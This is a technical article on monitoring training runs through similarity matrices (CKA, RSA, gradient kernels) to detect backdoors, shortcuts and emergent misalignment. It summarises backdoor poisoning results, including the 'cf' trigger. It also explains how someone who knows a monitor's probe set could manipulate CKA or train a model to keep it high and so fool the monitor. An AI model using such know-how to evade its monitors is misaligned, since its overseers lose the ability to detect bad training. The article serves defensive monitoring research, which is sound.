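# Monitoring training through changes in how a model relates examples to one another

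## What a training monitor reads and what it should catch

Training monitoring means measuring a neural network while it learns, so that its developers can notice unwanted behaviour before anyone uses it. One way to do this is to choose a small, fixed set of examples, check at regular intervals which ones the network treats as alike, and track how the groupings change. If a network used to group animal photographs by species and now groups them by scenery, it has probably learned something its developers did not want, even if its test scores have not changed. Comparing examples takes more work than measuring things such as the training error or how far the network's internal numbers have moved, so it is only worthwhile if it catches problems that those measurements miss.

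### How a network learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function. An input, such as a photograph or a sentence turned into numbers, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, which are adjustable coefficients that stay the same from one input to the next, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the input. The last layer gives the prediction, which is a label in a classifier and a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model.

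The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near 0 and a confident mistake has a large one. Standard training minimises the average loss over the training set, a point that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, make the start of their criticism. To lower the average, the training program computes a gradient: a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Then it moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

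new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

It repeats this step thousands or millions of times, each time on a small batch of examples.

Language models are usually trained in more than one stage. Pre-training uses an enormous body of general text, and fine-tuning continues on a smaller, more specialised set. During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. How often they save them limits what a monitor can detect. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints every 10 steps, so they could see that runs on insecure code and runs on secure code diverged after about 40 steps.

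### Three things to catch

A backdoor is behaviour planted through training that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calls this behaviour the payload. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, built a film-review classifier with a backdoor in which meaningless words such as "cf" turn a negative verdict positive. Adding "cf" to one review that complained of a lifeless film raised the model's confidence that the review was positive from 0.10% to 100%. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, the trigger flipped the verdict on every negative review in the test, while accuracy on ordinary reviews was 93.1%, compared with 92.9% for a model with no backdoor.

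The second thing a monitor should catch is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the example of a network that seems to recognise cows but in fact relies on grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) had already shown that recognition systems classified cows correctly in Alpine pastures but missed or mislabelled them on beaches. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), distinguishes correlations in the data from shortcuts. The correlation between cows and grass in the photographs becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it, so inspecting the data can reveal the correlation but not whether the model relies on it.

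A monitor should also catch shifts in values, meaning what the model recommends and endorses across many situations. A model fine-tuned on plausible but harmful medical advice can become harmful on subjects unrelated to medicine, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested such a model on 168 prompts from outside the training domain, eight times each, and found that 360 of the 1,344 answers (26.8%) were misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training on subtly incorrect advice produced slightly more misalignment than training on obviously incorrect advice.

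### Why the average loss looks normal

Average training loss can miss a backdoor partly because the poisoned examples are such a small share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues used 250 documents to plant backdoors in language models of up to 13 billion weights. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Even if the loss on every poisoned token dropped by 10, an enormous change, the average would fall by only 0.000016, far less than the ordinary variation between batches. Even where poisoned examples are more common, a model that has learned the backdoor predicts them well, so their loss ends up low too. Accuracy on clean data also helps little. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), 50 poisoned examples were enough to make the trigger fully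 effective in the less concealed form of the attack, and validation accuracy fell by at most 0.1 points, from 94.8% to 94.7%.

Dilution has less to do with shortcuts. If nearly every cow in the data stands on grass, a model that detects grass makes nearly the same predictions as one that detects cows, and so has nearly the same loss. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the two are also indistinguishable on a test set drawn from the same source. To measure how much this can hide, Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds, mostly in the natural pairing, and trained a standard image model. It reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 97.3% on average in testing, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Breaking down the training accuracy by combination would not have revealed the problem, because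 the model had memorised the exceptions and scored 100% on every combination.

The training loss is a poor way to detect a shift in values because it measures only how well the model reproduces the medical answers in the training set. Those answers contain bad advice, so the loss falls as the model learns to give it. The loss includes no questions about other subjects, such as marriage or boredom. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) also reports an argument by Soligo and colleagues that the broadly misaligned solution has a lower loss than the narrow one and is more stable. If so, the loss curve may look slightly better for the more broadly misaligned model.

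### Four kinds of signal

Weight-space signals come from the weights or their updates. The simplest is the size of the change since the start of training, but every fine-tune changes the weights, and it is hard to know what an ordinary change looks like. Khilar subtracted a trusted model's weights from a suspect model's and ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acted on it. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model gave rankings that correlated at 0.78, so most of what the raw ranking picked up was unrelated to a backdoor. The trigger stood out only after Khilar scored each token against a handful of clean fine-tunes.

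Loss-based signals use the average training loss or the losses of individual examples, which contain information lost in averaging. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defence that uses individual losses to isolate suspected poisoned examples during training, then makes the model unlearn them through gradient ascent.

A direction-based signal measures how far a model's average activation has moved along a chosen direction. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) obtained a direction for harmlessness by instructing a model to be safe, then to ignore all safety limits, and taking the difference between its average activations under the two instructions. They did the same for six other traits, including honesty and power-seeking. At every checkpoint, they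 ran 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far the average activation had moved along each of the seven directions.

Relational signals come from similarities between pairs of examples. These similarities form a similarity matrix, whose entry (i, j) measures how similarly the model treats examples i and j. They can be computed from activations, gradients, or how closely the examples' losses rise and fall together. *Follow the Gradient*, for instance, tests whether the gradients of insecure-code training examples align with the gradients of the trained model's harmful answers.

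Direction-based and relational signals are both often computed from activations, so it is easy to attribute the results of one to the other. But either can change while the other stays the same. If the activations for every prompt move the same distance in the same direction, their average moves but the distances between prompts do not change. Those distances can also change while the average stays fixed, as when prompts move closer to some prompts and further from others. A strong result for Nghiem and colleagues' seven directions is therefore no evidence about whether a similarity matrix would have worked.

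### Two cows and two camels

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a training set in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network can reduce its training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) presents a numerical version of this example, with separate features for animal and background and the animal feature scaled to a hundredth of the background's strength. A model that relies only on the animal feature then needs large weights, which is one reason training might settle on the background.

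Take an even simpler version, with invented numbers. The training set holds only cows on grass and camels on sand. The probe set, the fixed examples on which the monitor measures every checkpoint, holds one picture of each possible combination. Let the similarity of two pictures be a points for showing the same animal plus b points for showing the same background, with a + b = 1. At an early checkpoint the model attends mostly to the animal, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1:

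| | Cow, grass | Cow, sand | Camel, grass | Camel, sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, grass | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Cow, sand | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Camel, grass | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Camel, sand | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The high values form two blocks, cows and camels. Later the model has started to sort by background, and the two numbers have changed places:

| | Cow, grass | Cow, sand | Camel, grass | Camel, sand |
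|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, grass | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Cow, sand | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Camel, grass | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Camel, sand | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Now the pairs are the two grass pictures and the two sand pictures. Training accuracy is 100% at both checkpoints because either rule labels every training picture correctly. The average similarity is also unchanged, because both tables contain the same numbers in different places. A monitor therefore has to track which examples pair up.

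The example also depends heavily on the choice of pictures. If the probe set had contained two cows on grass and two camels on sand, both checkpoints would have produced the same matrix, so someone had to think of including a cow on sand. Anyone with labelled pictures of that kind could skip the matrix and test the model on them, and would see accuracy on the four probes drop from 100% to 50%. But the matrix needs no labels, and it might start to change before the predictions do, though this would have to be tested in real networks.

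### Three different detection tasks

Surveys of backdoor defences sort them by when they act and what they inspect. *SoK* (2025), for example, distinguishes searching a dataset for malicious samples from deciding whether a model has a backdoor, and offline analysis from online checks during use. The same division works for shortcuts and shifts in values. What a monitor typically has to work with differs from task to task:

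| Task | Training data | Probe set | Clean reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find bad training examples | Yes, all of it | Sometimes a few cases of the bad behaviour | Usually not |
| Flag a bad checkpoint | Only if the monitor's owner runs the training | Usually | Often, to learn what is normal |
| Flag a bad input at use | Usually not | Some clean inputs for comparison | Usually not |

The first task produces a ranking of examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) falls under this task because it is about which pieces of advice in the training set cause the misalignment. A good ranking does not show whether anything is wrong, because one example will rank as the most suspicious even in a clean dataset.

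Methods that flag a checkpoint give one verdict on the whole model, but they require very different resources. The method of Nghiem and colleagues needs their probe prompts, the original model and a set of earlier runs whose behaviour has already been scored. Khilar's needs the original model and about five clean fine-tunes, and never runs the suspect model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs neither training data nor a clean reference model. It prompts a suspect model to output poisoned examples that the model has memorised, then searches that output for a trigger. A monitor that only runs harmless probes through the model would have difficulty detecting backdoors, because none of its probes is likely to contain the trigger.

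A check run while the model is in use sees inputs that contain the trigger if there is an attack, but it has to work from a single input and in little time. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* describes SentiNet, an image defence that cuts out the region that drove the model's decision, pastes it onto clean images and tests whether the model misclassifies them too.

### Counting the mistakes

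Nghiem and colleagues tested their monitor on 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous by their measure. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, a false negative rate (FNR) of 1.8%, and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones, a false positive rate (FPR) of 2.0%. On the same checkpoints, a monitor that read the training loss missed 47.0% of the dangerous ones, and one that read the overall size of the weight change missed 50.2%.

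Both rates depend on the alarm threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the probability that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The seven directions reached 0.989. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods but is a poor guide to the false alarm rate at the threshold in use. In the same comparison, two weaker detectors both had an AUROC of 0.939, but one flagged 4.8% of the safe checkpoints and the other 25.5%.

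An FPR of 2.0% sounds low, and in this test it was: 213 of the 218 alarms were real. But almost half of the checkpoints were dangerous, and in ordinary development one would hope for far fewer. If p is the share of dangerous checkpoints, the share of alarms that are real is

p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR]

With the FNR held at 1.8%, 100,000 checkpoints would give:

| Dangerous checkpoints | FPR | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
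|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.0% | 982 | 1,980 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0% | 98 | 1,998 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 98 | 10 | 91% |

In the second row, staff would investigate about twenty false alarms for every real one. Nghiem and colleagues intend an alarm to trigger a behavioural test of the flagged checkpoint. They describe such tests as resource-intensive, but running about 2,100 of them takes far fewer resources than testing all 100,000 checkpoints. The false alarms would be much harder to tolerate if each one halted an expensive training run.

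Small experiments cannot establish the rates in the lower rows. The 468 checkpoints came from only 36 runs, and checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the 95% interval for the 2.0% figure is 0.4% to 4.4%. None of the 12 runs that stayed safe set off an alarm, and all five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous. But zero alarms in 12 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 22% of safe runs. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 independent safe runs without an alarm.

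## Similarity matrices built from activations

The cow and camel tables used invented similarities. To measure real ones, a monitor runs the probe set through a checkpoint, records the activations at one layer, and compares the activations for each pair of examples.

### From activations to a table

Say the probe set has n examples and the layer has d neurons. The activations fill a matrix H with n rows and d columns, in which row hᵢ holds the layer's activations on example i. A language model has activations for every token, so someone also has to decide which ones stand for the whole text: the last token's, for instance, or the average over all tokens. The Gram matrix is then

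K = HHᵀ, so that Kᵢⱼ = hᵢ · hⱼ

The dot product hᵢ · hⱼ multiplies the two rows number by number and adds the results, so it is large when the same neurons are strongly active on both examples. K has n rows and n columns however wide the layer is, so it can be used to compare layers or models of different sizes. A kernel is a symmetric similarity function whose matrices have no negative eigenvalues, and the dot product is the simplest one. The RBF kernel, another common choice, gives a similarity of 1 to examples with identical activations. The similarity falls towards 0 as the distance between the activations grows, at a rate set by a width parameter.

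The first cow and camel table is a Gram matrix. For example, a layer could have four neurons, one each for cow, camel, grass and sand. A cow on grass would have activations (0.949, 0, 0.316, 0) and a cow on sand would have (0.949, 0, 0, 0.316). Their dot product is 0.949² = 0.9, as in the table.

Dot products also grow when activations get larger overall. Cosine similarity removes that effect by dividing by the lengths of the two rows: Kᵢⱼ / √(KᵢᵢKⱼⱼ), which lies between −1 and 1. The distance between two examples also follows from K:

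Dᵢⱼ = √(Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ)

### Centring

Suppose the layer had a fifth neuron, with an activation of 10 on every picture. Every dot product would rise by 100, and every cosine would lie between 0.990 and 1. The cow and camel pattern would still be there, but it would be very hard to see. Centring solves this by subtracting the average row of H from every row. In matrix form, with I the identity matrix and **1** a column of n ones,

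C = I − (1/n)**11**ᵀ and K̃ = CKC

The same result comes from subtracting from each entry of K its row and column averages and adding back the average of the whole table.

Centring removes any vector v added equally to every example, and the proof takes one line:

C(H + **1**vᵀ) = CH + (C**1**)vᵀ = CH, because C**1** = **1** − **1** = 0

### Comparing two tables

Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in neuroscience in 2008. A neuron in a monkey's brain has no obvious counterpart in a human brain scan or a computer model, so researchers could not compare the recordings directly. But if the monkey, the human and the model all process the same pictures, each yields a table of distances between pictures, and the tables have the same rows and columns. To compare two tables, RSA computes the correlation between the distances above their diagonals.

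Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two centred Gram matrices, K̃ and L̃:

CKA = Σ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K̃ᵢⱼ² × Σ L̃ᵢⱼ²)

with each sum running over all pairs i, j. The score is 1 if the tables are identical up to scale. The formula was already in use in research on kernel methods when Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, applied it to neural networks. RSA and CKA are close relatives: *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that, under certain conditions, CKA with the dot product is equivalent to RSA on "whitened" distance tables.

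The two cow and camel tables are small enough to do by hand. Every row in both averages 0.5, so centring just subtracts 0.5 from every entry. The first row becomes (0.5, 0.4, −0.4, −0.5) at the early checkpoint and (0.5, −0.4, 0.4, −0.5) at the late one. Multiplying them entry by entry gives 0.25 − 0.16 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.18, and the squares of either row add up to 0.82. The other rows give the same sums, so

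CKA = (4 × 0.18) / (4 × 0.82) = 0.22

Without centring, the score would be 0.65, because both tables contain the same large average. RSA gives −0.38 for the same pair of checkpoints. Part of the difference comes from the diagonal, where each picture's similarity to itself is 1 in both tables. These entries add to CKA, but RSA leaves them out. A threshold chosen for one score therefore can't be used for the other.

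### What CKA ignores

CKA stays at exactly 1 through three kinds of change:

- **Rotation.** If Q is an orthogonal matrix, which covers rotations, reflections and any reordering of the neurons, then (HQ)(HQ)ᵀ = HQQᵀHᵀ = HHᵀ.
- **Overall scaling.** Multiplying all activations by c multiplies K by c², which cancels in the formula.
- **A common shift.** Centring removes it, as above.

CKA changes when some neurons' activations grow and others shrink. Older measures based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for matching combinations of neurons in two layers, don't change under this or any other invertible linear transformation. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a measure gives the same score whatever the activations are if the layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. This matters for monitoring because a typical language model layer has thousands of neurons,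 while a probe set may have only a few hundred prompts.

The common shift is the most problematic of the three for a monitor, because centring removes exactly what Nghiem and colleagues' seven directions measure. Real shifts are never perfectly equal, so CKA would probably fall a little if fine-tuning moved every prompt towards harmful behaviour, but only because of the uneven part of the shift. Splitting the prompts into groups can make this worse. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computed CKA separately on harmful and harmless prompts, so centring also removed any shift of one group relative to the other.

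### Ten examples in a thousand

CKA is also weak at detecting a large change in a few examples. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 500 in each of two classes, and an idealised layer assigns a similarity of +1 to every pair from the same class and −1 to every pair from different classes. If yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class of example i, the similarity matrix is K = yyᵀ. Centring doesn't change K because the entries of y sum to 0.

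At a later checkpoint, ten examples have changed class, five in each direction. The new list y′ agrees with y in 990 places and disagrees in 10, so

CKA = (y · y′)² / 1,000² = (990 − 10)² / 1,000² = 0.9604

(If all ten come from the same class, CKA is 0.9608.) Every similarity between those ten examples and the other 990 has changed sign, but these make up only 2 × 10 × 990 = 19,800 of the million entries that CKA pools. In general, if a share f of the examples changes class in this balanced way, CKA is (1 − 2f)². Nearly 15% of the examples would have to change before it fell to 0.5. A handful of poisoned examples that began to cluster together would have a similarly small effect on CKA.

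A fall to 0.96 is also much smaller than the falls that harmless training can cause. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about who did what to whom in a sentence. They computed CKA between the original model and a checkpoint saved after each pass through the data. Early layers barely changed, but CKA in deeper layers fell to between 0.25 and 0.49 as the models learned the task.

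If none of the ten examples is in the probe set, CKA stays at exactly 1. A random probe set of 100 drawn from the 1,000 has about a 35% chance of missing all ten. Even with a large and varied probe set, the score depends partly on which examples are in it. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that whether similarities between models on one dataset carry over to another depends mainly on the models' training objective, and less on their architecture or size.

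The table still contains the information that CKA loses. For each example that changed class, the new row has a correlation of about −0.98 with the old one, so comparing rows one by one would identify all ten.

### Whether CKA tracks behaviour

The example above is artificial, and real networks may change in ways that are easier to measure. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested this on BERT, a family of language models. It compared CKA with two measures that work on the activations directly instead of on pairs of examples. PWCCA is a weighted form of CCA. Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference.

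In their first experiment, they split the last layer's activations into principal components, directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and deleted these one at a time, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they trained a simple classifier on what remained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the normal difference between two networks trained from different random starting points. CKA reached that level only after 97% of the components were deleted, when the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance reached it with about 85% of the components deleted, and PWCCA with about 55%.

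Ding and colleagues then collected sets of representations that differed in various ways, and calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the actual differences in behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure put the differences in exactly the right order:

| What varied | Behaviour compared | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer, pre-training seed | Classifying film reviews | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
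| Deleted components, pre-training seed | Classifying film reviews | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed only | Accuracy where a word-overlap shortcut fails | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numbers | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |

The third row is the closest to what a monitor would need to do. It covers 100 models fine-tuned from the same starting model on the same task, differing only in random seed. They did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on sentences designed to defeat the shortcut ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures were computed only from activations on ordinary sentences, yet they partly tracked this difference. This is encouraging for detecting shortcuts without examples that expose them. But a correlation of 0.462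 is far too weak to decide whether any particular model relies on a shortcut, and the correlations in the last two rows are weaker still.

### Why large features hide small ones

CKA misses deleted components because of how it weights them. Kornblith and colleagues show that it can also be written as

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² × Σⱼ μⱼ²)

where uᵢ is the pattern of the i-th principal component across the examples at one checkpoint, λᵢ is proportional to the variance it accounts for, and vⱼ and μⱼ are the same for the other checkpoint. A component that keeps its pattern between checkpoints contributes in proportion to its variance squared. One with a tenth of the variance therefore counts for a hundredth as much.

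This is a problem because the most important features don't always have the most variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had to output two features separately, an easy one (the value of a single input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs was odd). The trained networks got both right every time on new data, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. In a similar experiment described in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%.

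Those two figures show what a monitor could miss. Suppose that a later checkpoint kept the easy feature and replaced the hard one with something unrelated of the same size. Ignoring all other variance, CKA would be

0.50² / (0.50² + 0.05²) = 0.99

even though the network had stopped computing one of its two answers.

Part of the imbalance in the 2024 experiments came from the order in which features were learned. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it. A feature present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%. This imbalance can make RSA results badly misleading. Two networks that both computed whether sums were odd or even could look less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only simple copies.

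It is unclear what this bias implies for backdoors. A trigger added in fine-tuning is rare and learned late, which should keep its variance small, but a single odd word is also easy to detect, which should increase it. The bias is also not universal. In one task with ResNets (image networks with shortcut connections between layers), Lampinen and colleagues found that object shape, the hardest feature to learn, took up more variance than colour, the easiest. A developer therefore cannot assume either that an unwanted feature will take up little variance or that it will take up enough to see.

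### Moving the score without changing the behaviour

CKA can also fall a long way when nothing important has happened. In the thousand-example case, if every example stays in its class but one moves 100 units in a new direction, that example is about a hundred times as far from the centre as the rest. CKA then drops by 0.90 to 0.10, compared with a drop of 0.04 when ten examples change class.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general version of this. If some examples stay where they are and the rest all move the same distance in the same direction, CKA approaches a limit, usually far below 1, as that distance grows. They tested this on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In a trained network's last hidden layer, they moved the activations for one class away from the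 others without crossing any class boundary. CKA quickly fell to nearly 0, while the same linear classifier still got more than 90% of the images right.

Davari and colleagues also manipulated CKA on purpose. They took a network with 85.9% accuracy and computed CKA between every pair of its layers, which gives a grid that researchers often use to describe how a network is organised. Then they trained the network to produce a different grid while keeping its outputs the same. The resulting grids resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. In a similar manipulation, they found that training had pushed part of one class far away from everything else, which is the change their theorem describes.

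These grids compare layers of a single network rather than checkpoints, which are what a training monitor compares. But the weakness is in the CKA formula, so anyone who controls the training and knows the probe set could presumably exploit it in a monitor too. A fall in CKA is therefore a reason to check for outliers before considering more worrying explanations.

### The case for CKA, and some repairs

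Kornblith and colleagues' main evidence for CKA is a matching test. They trained ten networks with the same architecture from different random starting points and, for each layer of one network, looked for the most similar layer in another. The correct match was the layer at the same depth. CKA found it 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best CCA method. On transformers, all the methods did reasonably well. They also defend CKA's weighting by variance, arguing that networks trained from different starting points develop similar large components, so distances between examples, which depend mostly on those components, are a consistent feature of what networks learn.

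Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on CKA in general, and that some of their transformations may not arise in many applications. They urge the most caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was produced, as with pre-trained models downloaded from the internet. Deliberate manipulation is less of a concern for a company monitoring its own training run, but outliers can still arise by accident.

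*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains an easily corrected flaw in CKA, which is that the score drifts towards 1, even for unrelated data, as the number of neurons grows relative to the number of examples. For two sets of pure random noise with n examples and d neurons, the score is about d / (n + d), which is 0.95 with 4,096 neurons and 200 examples. The inflation is smaller for real activations because they vary along far fewer directions than they have neurons, but a monitor with a small probe set should still use the debiased version, which leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the centring to match. Debiased CKA can go below 0. It gives −0.32 for the four cow and camel pictures, close to the RSA score, but it does not help with the case of the ten examples in a thousand.

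Other repairs use only close neighbours. In one manipulation, Davari and colleagues pulled two clouds of points apart without changing the shape of either, and the similarity score from a narrow RBF kernel did not change. But the same kernel found the right layer only 80.6% of the time in Kornblith and colleagues' test. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula for a variant called CKNNA, which counts a pair of examples only if each is among the other's nearest neighbours in both representations. This could make it worse for monitoring, because an example whose neighbours have all been replaced drops out of the sum.

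Ding and colleagues favour Procrustes distance, which was never far behind the best measure in their tests. It weights components by variance instead of variance squared, so it can help with small features. For the replaced hard feature, it would cover 9% of its range, compared with 1% for CKA. It doesn't help with small numbers of examples. With the ten examples, it would cover only 2% of its range, compared with 4% for CKA.

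Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together and being clear about which kind of similarity each one captures. Researchers can also test behaviour directly through model stitching, in which they join the first layers of one network to the last layers of another and see how well the combined network works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that the result is easier to interpret than CKA, whose values have no intuitive meaning.

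### Newer tests

A 2023 survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, found that no measure had consistently beaten the others in earlier tests, which were mostly small and used different standards. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger benchmark that applies the same six tests to 24 measures, including CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance, across 14 network architectures and seven datasets.

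Two of the six tests are especially relevant to monitoring. In the shortcut test, Klabunde and colleagues add an artificial clue about the correct label to the training data. They train one group of five models on clues that are always right, another on random clues, and others on clues that are right for a fixed share of the examples. A good measure should rate models within a group as more alike than models from different groups. The label test works the same way, but with groups trained on correct, partly random or fully random labels. Both tests start from models known to differ, and a measure can pass by ranking pairs correctly. Monitoring is harder in one respect, because it requires deciding whether a single change is large enough to worry about.

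The amount of change may not be informative at all. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with either true or shuffled labels. They used CKA to measure how much each network's similarity matrix, built from gradients instead of activations, changed over training. The amount of change did not distinguish networks that had learned something real about the images from those that had only memorised shuffled labels.

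Using CKA as a training target can raise it on the training data without making representations more alike on other data. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) describes twelve training runs meant to make representations of neural data from different subjects more alike, with CKA as part of the objective. CKA rose on the training batches, but on held-out data, average agreement measured by RSA fell from 0.153 with no CKA term to 0.135 with the strongest one. A developer who trained a model to keep its CKA high could therefore get a high score on the probe set even if the model's representations of other examples had changed.

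## Gradient kernels and influence between examples

An activation table describes how a checkpoint represents examples. During a training run, a developer may also want to know how training on one example next would change the model's answers to others. Gradients give an estimate of this effect for each pair of examples, and the estimates for all pairs form another similarity matrix.

### One training step

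Let f(x) be a single output of the network, such as the score for "cow" or the log-probability of a particular answer. Its gradient ∇f(x) is defined like the gradient of the loss, with the output in place of the loss. A training step on x changes the weights by

Δweights = −η e ∇f(x)

where η is the learning rate and e is the slope of the loss with respect to the output (for squared error, the prediction minus the target). If the step is small, the output on another example x′ changes by

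Δf(x′) ≈ ∇f(x′) · Δweights = −η e × ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Only the inner product at the end depends on x′. It is the tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

A step that raises the output on x also raises the output on x′ if K is positive, lowers it if K is negative, and leaves it unchanged if K is 0. A network with several outputs has one value of K for every pair of outputs, so monitoring requires picking an output or taking an average.

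### Coupling inputs that share nothing

A network with three weights is enough to show how training changes the kernel. Let the input be two numbers and the output be f(x) = a(w·x), where w has two entries and a is a single number. The gradient with respect to a is w·x, and the gradient with respect to w is ax, so

K(x, x′) = (w·x)(w·x′) + a²(x·x′)

The inputs x = (1, 0) and x′ = (0, 1) have dot product 0, so the second term vanishes. With a = 1 and w = (1, 0), the first term is 1 × 0 = 0, so the kernel is 0. Changing w to (1, 1) makes the first term 1 × 1 = 1, so the kernel is 1.

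Computing a gradient step on x confirms this. Suppose the target for x is 1 above the current output and the learning rate is 0.1. Starting from w = (1, 1), the step changes a to 1.1 and w to (1.1, 1), which raises the output on x′ from 1 to 1.1. Starting from w = (1, 0), the same step leaves the output on x′ at 0.

Ordinary training can create this coupling. Suppose the network starts at a = 1 and w = (1, 0) and is trained in very small steps to output 1 on both inputs. It ends at about a = 1.19 and w = (0.84, 0.84), where the kernel is 0.71. The two inputs still have nothing in common, but the network now uses the weight a for both.

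### The infinite-width theory

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel under that name and studied fully connected networks as their hidden layers become infinitely wide. They proved that in this limit the kernel does not depend on the random initial weights and stays constant throughout training. With squared error, the outputs then follow a linear differential equation, and the network learns fastest along the kernel's largest principal components.

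In that limit, a monitor based on the kernel would be useless because every checkpoint would give the same matrix. Real networks have finite width, so their kernels start out random and change as the weights move. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) point out that the best real networks do much better than fixed kernels built from random weights, which suggests that the change is a useful part of learning. In their small experiments, the kernel came to group examples by class.

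Guo and colleagues build on a formula that Pedro Domingos published in 2020. For training in very small steps on N examples,

final f(x) = initial f(x) − (1/N) Σₙ ∫ Kₜ(x, xₙ) eₙ(t) dt

where Kₜ is the kernel at time t and eₙ(t) is the slope of the loss on training example n. The prediction therefore depends on the kernel throughout training, and the last checkpoint's kernel covers only the end of that history. Guo and colleagues extended the formula to the optimisers that developers actually use. With Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, the plain inner product has to be replaced by a weighted one. A monitor that ignores this will mispredict which examples move together, though it may still be good enough to spot large changes.

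### What gradients add to activations

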